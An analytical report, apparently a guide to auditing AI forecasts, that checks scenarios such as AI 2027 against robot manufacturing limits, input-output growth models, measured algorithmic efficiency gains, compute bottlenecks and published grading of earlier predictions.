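| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
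| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but that trend is the least reliable. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure Denain and Rivière consider very speculative.

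They then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For comparison, they looked at earlier jumps in demand. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each jump, and the last column shows the second factor divided by the first.

| | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
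| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the highest and lowest cases. Leaving out rubber is debatable, since that industry started from almost nothing, as the humanoid industry is doing now. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and a robot company can't give such orders.

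If demand jumped at the end of 2027, when factories might be making 200,000 humanoids a year, this range of accelerations would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

### Factories, workers and gears

Denain and Rivière also estimated output based on the factories and parts that humanoids require, and got lower numbers. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting a car plant is faster than building a new factory. Ford switched a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

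Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that the plants would need 40,000 workers to build them and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them.

These figures are based on one small factory, Agility's RoboFab, which makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and aims for 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 6,000, at least 12 times its present output. This is a reasonable guess for a mature industry, because RoboFab would then make about as many robots per square foot as a car plant makes cars. The staffing estimate is weaker. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000.

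Parts are a tighter limit than floor space. Electric motors spin fast but weakly, so most joints need a precision gear, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary gears, four cycloidal gears and about twelve strain wave gears. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gears a year, and each supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Other machines also use these gears, so the actual limit is lower.

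Tripling gear production would not triple the number of humanoids that could be built, because the world makes only enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders for 1.25 million. More dexterous robots would also need more gears. The latest version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, gears per robot could triple or more.

However, gears are much easier to make than advanced chips, because they need precision of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one.

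They combined these limits into a forecast for the end of 2030, three years after the shock. They think an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Manufacturers would spend much of the first year building capacity, which leaves only about two years of rapid growth.

### AI 2027's million robots a month

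Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. The robot production in AI 2027 can be checked against the second kind of limit.

In the *AI 2027* ending where the AI race continues, a superintelligent AI reaches the public in mid-2028. The United States and China then set up special economic zones, where the AI manages construction and governments waive most rules. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, or 12 million a year.

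The text doesn't specify what kind of robot it means. Its robots have to build factories, so humanoids are a better comparison than vacuum cleaners and drones, though specialised machines would do some of the work. With vacuum cleaners and drones included, the world was already making 4 million robots a month in 2025. The next table converts 12 million humanoids a year into the inputs that Denain and Rivière counted.

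| | Needed for 12 million a year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Factory space | 133 million square feet | 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas |
| Construction workers | 48,000 | at least 260,000 for the scenario's US data centres in 2027 |
| Factory staff | 48,000 to 144,000 | about 950,000 at RoboFab's planned density |
| Planetary gears | 72 million | 3 million made a year |
| Cycloidal gears | 48 million | 2 million made a year |

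Space and workers are unlikely to stop the build-out. The robots would need about as much floor space as plants making 13 million cars, and the world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. In the scenario, people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay. Gear production is a much bigger problem because it would have to grow 24-fold.

The requirement ratio depends on how fast industry could respond by the end of 2028. The first three rows below assume that people run the factories. The last two use the guess in the scenario's appendix that superintelligent managers could convert the economy about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. Both rows start from production of about 320,000 humanoids a year in mid-2028 and apply that faster pace for six months.

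| Assumption | Humanoids a year at the end of 2028 | Requirement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Present gear supply | 0.5 million | 24 |
| Gear supply doubles by 2028 | 1 million | 12 |
| Trend accelerates 2.2-fold from the end of 2027 | 1.1 million | 11 |
| US fighter planes, at five times the speed | 4.2 million | 2.9 |
| US tanks, at five times the speed | 13 million | 0.9 |

With human managers, the robot build-out requires at least ten times the available capacity. Twelve million robots a year, or a million a month, would be an optimistic forecast even for the end of 2030. With the fivefold speed-up, production reaches a million a month between the end of 2028 and March 2029, which is close enough to the story's date.

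The result therefore depends almost entirely on a guess that the writers call very uncertain. Tesla took eight months from breaking ground in Shanghai to building its first trial cars. At five times that speed, it would have taken seven weeks. Better management could remove many delays, but setting concrete and making machine tools would still take time.

The story also seems to contradict itself. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and "large parts of the ocean". According to the appendix, growth in the story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which means a doubling every seven or eight months. At that rate, factories would have made about 33 million robots by the start of 2030. If each robot and its share of the factories took up 1,000 square metres, together they would cover slightly more than the area of Belgium, or less than 0.01% of the ocean. Covering 1%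 would take over 100 times as many robots. The ocean claim may be based on the much faster doublings that the appendix discusses for later technology, but then the growth figure is wrong.

### Counting the whole supply chain

*AI 2027* supports a doubling time of about a year by pointing out that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes more than its own weight in cars each year. But the plant buys its steel, tyres and chips from other factories, which also need copying. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes these factories by using input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from the others.

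An example economy with two industries, in which robots do all the work for free, shows how the method works. Each machine in the machine shop builds one new machine a year from four tons of steel, and each machine in the steelworks makes four tons of steel a year. One machine in ten wears out each year.

With 100 machines, the best split is 50 in the steelworks and 50 in the machine shop. In a year, the steelworks makes 200 tons of steel and the shop turns it into 50 machines, 10 of which replace worn-out ones. The stock therefore grows by 40 machines, a rate of 0.40 a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.40, or about 1.7 years. Someone who looked only at the machine shop would expect each machine to copy itself in a year.

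The split also affects growth. If 90 of the 100 machines started in the steelworks, the shop could build only 10 in the first year, just enough to replace the ones that wore out.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 US sectors, using tables for 2017. If x lists the output of every sector, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what the sectors use up, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment the sectors need in order to grow at rate g. Nothing goes to consumers. The highest possible g is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

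With free labour, the economy doubles in 1.1 years. Binder then adds costs and delays one at a time. The table gives doubling times in years for three levels of factory use. "Round the clock" allows for maintenance, and "non-stop" is a theoretical maximum.

| | Current hours | Round the clock | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
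| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots make little difference because Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost all the time, so it replaces several people. Consumption matters most. When people consume roughly half of the output that could otherwise go into growth, as in the last row, the doubling time nearly doubles.

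Binder's result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two results aren't independent. Both use US government data on equipment, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% now, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%. Like the toy economy with 90 machines in the steelworks, the United States has most of its equipment in the wrong places for growing that fast.

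In a second study, Binder modelled the change using 71 sectors, with consumption never falling below today's level. Electricity generation grows slowest among the important sectors, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. It takes about four years to double, and about two more to double again. How fast the economy grows depends surprisingly little on the initial investment. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if 13% of GDP initially goes into automated industry, and in about twelve if only 0.1% does.

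In Binder's model, robot numbers pass 20 million around the fourth year if factories run round the clock. Denain and Rivière forecast a similar number, although Binder's economy can use robots from the start. AI 2027 is much faster, with its zones producing 12 million robots a year within six months of opening. Justifying that pace requires better technology as well as automation, because Binder's model already assumes that robots can do every job.

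The transition also matters for *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which GDP grows by 50% in 2032. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, which is slower than Binder's maximum and so passes that test. But an economy that started automating in 2031 would probably still be short of machinery and power stations in 2032. (GDP and physical output can also diverge when prices change, so this comparison is rough.)

Binder later lowered the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months by letting production methods change. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because the economy would outgrow a machine built to last 30 years long before it wore out.

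Since 1947 US industry has replaced workers with equipment, so each ton of steel now ties up more machinery. If robot labour were nearly free, an old mill design with many workers and few machines could be the better choice. Binder's model picks the cheapest available method for each of 97 products from tables going back to 1947. Binder acknowledges that some of these adjustments are uncertain. A product made in 1947 also isn't always the same as its modern equivalent, so the one-year figure is safer for an audit.

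### Why the estimates differ

Denain and Rivière assume that human workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Their forecast covers three years, a period in which the number of gears and finished factories matters most. Binder calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow once it has the right mix of industries. Both could be right, because an economy could take several years to make its first 10 million humanoids and then double every year.

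An auditor should therefore use the Epoch AI study for the first few years after robots become capable, Binder's transition model for the next few, and the maximum growth rate only after that. Many scenarios are wrong because they assume the maximum rate from the first day.

### Missing recipes

Nobody made a robot that could do every job in 2017, so that year's tables have no entry for one. Binder put together a list of inputs from similar industries, with machinery and electronics as the largest parts. Errors in this list may not matter much. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in 2.1 years at current hours.

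A more serious problem is that each sector is an average. A shortage of precision gears or EUV machines doesn't show in the average for a much larger industry that can grow quickly as a whole. When a reader suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed and that the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding. Binder admitted that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck, and that growth could be much slower if AI needs a thousand times more computing than the brain.

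That reply works better for the long run than for the next few years. ASML's output of EUV machines, for example, will fall far short of doubling every year, because its suppliers can't expand that fast.

Some tasks might also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. This assumes that a former accountant can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if that task is surgery or repairing chip-making equipment.

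### Delays and minerals

Construction delays slow growth less than their full length suggests, because builders use materials gradually. In a two-year project, the average brick or beam waits only about a year for the building to be finished. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a wait of one year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.2 years.

These building times don't include queues, though. The five-year wait for a gas turbine, for example, is mostly due to other customers' earlier orders. Binder is right to leave the queue out of a maximum growth rate, because an economy that kept expanding its turbine factories would eventually clear it, but a scenario set in 2029 has to include it.

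Minerals are a weaker objection. Binder estimates that as the economy grew, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton, because the best ores run out first. Mining is a small part of the economy, so this would lower a growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02.

Oil is a harder case because building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, and nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is too little, so the solar figure is optimistic.

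### Possible or likely?

Grilo (2026) objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little idea of how likely it is. This seems right, because the calculation starts from AI and robots that can do all the work, and input-output tables contain no evidence about whether or when anybody will build them.

Binder argues that competition between countries would make it hard for governments to prevent an industrial explosion. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become far richer within a few years. That is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last, but it is a political argument, and the production data don't strengthen it. Binder also thinks that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. If so, the most useful evidence about the date of an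 industrial explosion would come from robots at work, such as how many factory jobs a humanoid can do for a whole shift without help.

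## Efficiency gains: what measurements say about doing more with the same hardware

If a scenario needs more chips or electricity than anyone could supply, its writer can reply that better algorithms will do the same work with less. The hardware required is

H = T ÷ (e_h × e_a)

where T is the capability target, e_h is hardware efficiency and e_a is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a given amount of computing yields. If the target stays fixed, a tenfold gain in e_a cuts the hardware tenfold, along with its power and cost. A scenario with a requirement ratio of 3 needs a threefold gain.

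An efficiency gain can lower a scenario's requirements only if the scenario hasn't already counted it. *Situational Awareness*, for example, assumes roughly threefold algorithmic progress a year on top of its growth in hardware, so using the same progress to shrink its 100-gigawatt cluster would count it twice. AI 2040 specifies the hardware itself, at 60 billion H100-equivalents, so better algorithms can't reduce the power those chips need. They could only make a similar scenario possible with fewer chips.

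### The falling price of a given score

The fastest measured gains are in price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

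In that example, the price fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest for scores that models have only just reached. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

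Prices also reflect more than algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Dividing the 13-fold change by 1.49 to remove this hardware gain leaves about 8.7-fold, which still includes changes in profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up.

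In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors pay for part of the price cuts. This would distort the trend only if the losses had grown relative to sales. Another commenter, Mira, argued that the price of finished work falls more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score, because it also covers failed attempts, checking and a person to approve the result. That seems right, and it matters for any scenario in which AI does whole jobs.

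### More agents from the same chips

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with a performance index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Memory and communication matter for agents because of their long contexts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long-context agent workloads now make up most of the traffic that AI companies serve.

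The extra factor of 1.8 comes from better hardware, so it belongs in the hardware term, e_h. An auditor who credits it to algorithms and also counts the new chips' faster memory counts it twice. The factor can still bring a scenario within the available capacity. If agents seemed to need 1.5 times that capacity when measured by raw speed, a 1.8-fold correction would lower the ratio to about 0.83. But Li's figure covers a single year, and the next generation of chips may not bring a similar gain.

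### Where algorithmic progress comes from

The best-known estimate is that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that the total may be about ten times too high, because computing budgets grew at the same time as methods improved. That would lower the yearly rate to 2.0-fold.

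In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than half. The separate savings multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold saving. A scenario that multiplies the gains from a list of inventions will therefore probably overstate the total.

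Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less for a harder one. They extrapolated this to a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer at 2023 computing budgets. Dividing computing better between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain and also mattered more at large scale. These two changes made up 88% of the gain the researchers could explain, on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributed about 2.6-fold.

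The extrapolation is long, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. If it holds, efficiency depends partly on scale, so a scenario that runs short of chips will also lose some of its algorithmic gains.

The result also depends on the starting point. The explained gain is 3,360-fold when measured from the LSTM, but only about 9.5-fold over six years, or 1.5-fold a year, when measured from an early transformer. Gundlach and colleagues left out better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens because the estimates were so uncertain. Including both at their highest values would raise the rate to about 1.9-fold a year. None of these figures covers the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, so current progress may be faster.

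### Cheaper use and first arrival

Records of what it costs to achieve a given test score begin only after some model has achieved it, so they leave out what it took to achieve it first. Companies have mostly reached new scores by using more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year.

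If algorithms also improved 2.5-fold a year, the combined gain was 12.5-fold a year, with hardware contributing nearly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. If training budgets stopped growing, the best models' yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would, as a rough estimate, fall from 14 points to about 5. It might fall further, because some algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale.

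Falling prices can reasonably support a scenario that requires more copies of an existing AI, but a scenario that requires the first superhuman researcher has to be checked against the slower rates of efficiency gain in training.

| Measure | Yearly gain | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a score just reached | 75-fold | wider use of a new capability |
| Price of a given score, average | 13-fold | wider use of known capabilities |
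| The same, excluding better chips | 8.7-fold | the same, if the audit counts chips separately |
| Price of a score reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | wider use of older capabilities |
| Training computing for a given performance | 2.0- to 2.5-fold | reaching new capabilities |

### Demand that outgrows efficiency

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. The same can happen with AI. A tenfold efficiency gain reduces the total hardware needed only if the amount of AI work grows less than tenfold.

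So far, AI companies' power use and spending on computing have kept growing despite efficiency gains. Epoch AI found that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while better chips raised its computing power about fourfold a year. If algorithms also improved 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI's hardware did about ten times as much each year as the year before, but still needed three times the electricity. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

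Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would multiply usage 4,096-fold. But cheap models leave plenty of room for growth. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they all ran on such models.

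Efficiency gains are a better reason to lower the estimate for a fixed task than to lower a forecast of total use. A company that needs exactly 600,000 AI researchers can run them on fewer chips as algorithms improve. But better algorithms shouldn't lower a forecast of the world's electricity use unless something else limits demand, such as a treaty or a lack of money.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

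Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require computing power. If AI systems took over the research, the number of researchers could grow very quickly, but the number of chips could not. How much this would speed up progress depends on how easily research labour can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

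F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research computing, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing. The next table shows what happens if labour grows a thousandfold, computing stays fixed and the two have equal weight.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. The resulting estimate of 2.58 means labour can replace computing fairly easily.

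They then assumed that only experiments close to the size of the leading models count. These get more expensive as models grow, so cheaper chips don't make them cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

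The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied it to every company and year, so the second version treats the number of large experiments as constant. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

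In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate θA^φF^λ, where A is the current quality of algorithms, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated work. If σ is above 1, progress can explode without new chips when φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research found possible. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Human researchers could then have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

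People who expect fast progress reply that good researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result, the same chips can test a thousand ideas instead of one. The evidence from language models is mixed. In 2020 OpenAI researchers misjudged how to divide computing between model size and data, partly because their experiments were too small, and the field corrected the mistake only in 2022. But Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's growing advantage in very small models.

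Even a high σ would not remove every limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three more possible shortages: human labour for tasks that AI can't do, computing power to run the AI researchers, and computing power to train the next model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI can replace human researchers, but its model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its results don't answer this objection.

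The most recent evidence is METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, according to a summary by Globaia. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's computing was also growing very quickly, so the finding is good evidence for a scenario in which the supply of chips keeps growing. It is of little use for one in which chips run short, where progress would depend most on better algorithms.

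### The test, applied to AI 2027

A scenario writer can reasonably rely on an efficiency gain if they state how large it is and when it happens, so that an auditor can compare it with the measured rate for the same kind of gain. Saying only that "algorithms will improve" is not enough, because that could be used to explain away any shortage.

AI 2027 meets the first two conditions, since Dean's fivefold fall in model size takes place between the second and fourth quarters of 2027, a rate of 25-fold a year. The next table compares this rate with measured rates and shows how many of their allotted million H100-equivalents the AI researchers would need.

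| Efficiency gain | Model size after six months (trillion parameters) | Hardware needed (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Training, 2.5-fold a year | 8 | 3.2 |
| Average price excluding chips, 8.7-fold a year | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| AI 2027, 25-fold a year | 2 | 0.8 |
| Newly reached score excluding chips, 50-fold a year | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The training row shows a small effect because developers usually increase model size and data together, so a 2.5-fold saving in computing shrinks the model only about 1.6-fold. The two price rows are high estimates because they are calculated as if the whole fall in price came from smaller models.

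The training rate is the fairer comparison for the fivefold fall, because Dean's model also improves in 2027 from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. At that rate, a fivefold reduction in size would take about three and a half years, so research would have to run seven times as fast as normal to achieve it in six months. If the model only had to stay as good as it was, the fivefold fall would be believable, because prices for newly reached scores have fallen faster than that.

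The story assumes much more than that. Dean's multiplier for the speed of AI research rises from 4 in the first quarter to 10, 50 and then 2,000. Dean expects experiments to become a bottleneck and raises their share of the company's computing from 14% to 35% during the year. Since the company's total hardware also grows, computing for experiments rises about 5.4-fold, while the speed of research rises 500-fold. Each unit of experimental computing therefore has to produce more than 90 times as much progress.

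Suppose instead that research can speed up only as fast as computing for experiments grows, as a σ near zero implies. Starting from Dean's multiplier of 4, research would reach about 8 times normal speed in the second quarter and 21 times in the fourth. The model could still shrink fivefold on schedule, which would use up about half of the progress made in those six months. The AI workforce would then fit on its chips. But the other half would have to make the model superintelligent, with research running at about a hundredth of the speed Dean assumes for the end of the year.

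## How published AI scenarios have scored against events

Nobody knows how often detailed AI scenarios fail, because nobody has taken a random sample of them and checked what happened. People mostly check the scenarios that became famous. Few of those include many numbers, and their own writers or enthusiasts usually do the grading. The available counts differ so much that averaging them would be meaningless.

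Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published a story called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader judged 19 of the story's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6 because of an adding error.) The share judged fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The reader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, another of AI 2027's writers.

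An enthusiast tracks 53 predictions from AI 2027 and published the first year's results in *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026). It rated 27 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging", and 9 were not yet testable. The tracker has no category for wrong predictions, so the worst rating a prediction can get is "behind".

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects the most prominent public forecasts about AI. By August, it had graded five of its twelve forecasts. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

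The failure rate is 20% for Kokotajlo's story, 13% for the AI 2027 predictions with a clear status, and 80% for the loud forecasts. Even a story made of good predictions will usually go wrong somewhere. If ten independent predictions each have an 80% chance of coming true, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will. It is more useful to measure how far off each quantity was, and in which direction.

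### The pace of AI 2027

The most detailed grading of any AI scenario is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, although the writers were grading their own work. They give each quantity a pace:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a value ÷ time the world took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace on those dates is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. (The project's own score for valuation was 0.44, so it probably measured from slightly different points.)

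As of February, events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing and research staff to grow more slowly.

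According to a note the writers added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought from the start that events would probably run behind the story, so a pace below 1 doesn't mean they were surprised.

### Which average?

The 65% comes from averaging within each category of prediction and then across the categories, a method that gives between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

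The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing, which was mostly on pace. If those seven had scored exactly 1, the other eight would have to average 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because it is least certain about how much capability a given amount of computing produces. That is reasonable for predicting when AI will automate research, but checking a scenario's chip and power requirements takes a separate computing score, which neither average provides.

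One computing prediction may have failed. The project estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but the estimate was very uncertain because companies keep the size of their training runs private.

The scores also depend on which version of a forecast the grader uses. METR measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the project's published graph, which contained an error.

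Predictions about events are easier to get right than predictions about numbers. The project found most of its qualitative predictions on pace. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an enthusiast's review from that autumn, found that the events due in August had happened by the end of September, which is about 0.83 (5 ÷ 6) of the predicted pace. But the scenario had also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

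### From far behind to five months ahead

In February, the lowest score was 17%, for how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Most of the shortfall arose because the project had lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its estimate for the end of that year was close to what the story had assumed for the start of the year. The project said the speed-up had grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower base. Readers can't tell this apart from slow growth using a single pace figure.

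In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. Part of the change may come from a different list of predictions, because the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had gone well.

By November, the speed-up in AI research seemed to be ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their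 most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later, in which case AI systems doing research contributed little to the faster improvement.

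Outsiders can't settle this, because most of METR's key evidence is redacted, and METR thinks much of it has several plausible interpretations. In nine months, the same prediction has gone from the scenario's worst to one of its best, and its current grade depends on a private company's records. The chip figures, which outsiders can estimate from sales, have had no comparable reversal.

### The $55 billion prediction

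At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 projected for its leading company. The scenario projects $55 billion for the end of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly accounts suggest that it passed this level around the end of June 2026. Counting from April 2025, that took 15 months instead of 21, or 1.4 times the scenario's pace.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes the same comparison for September, when the scenario's figure is $38 billion and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. OpenAI, at about $50 billion in late November, had not quite reached the scenario's year-end figure, but Anthropic is the right comparison because the scenario's fictional company stands for whichever company leads.

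This is good evidence for the scenario's early revenue path but much weaker evidence for its 2027 events, because customers can pay for useful AI whether or not it later automates research.

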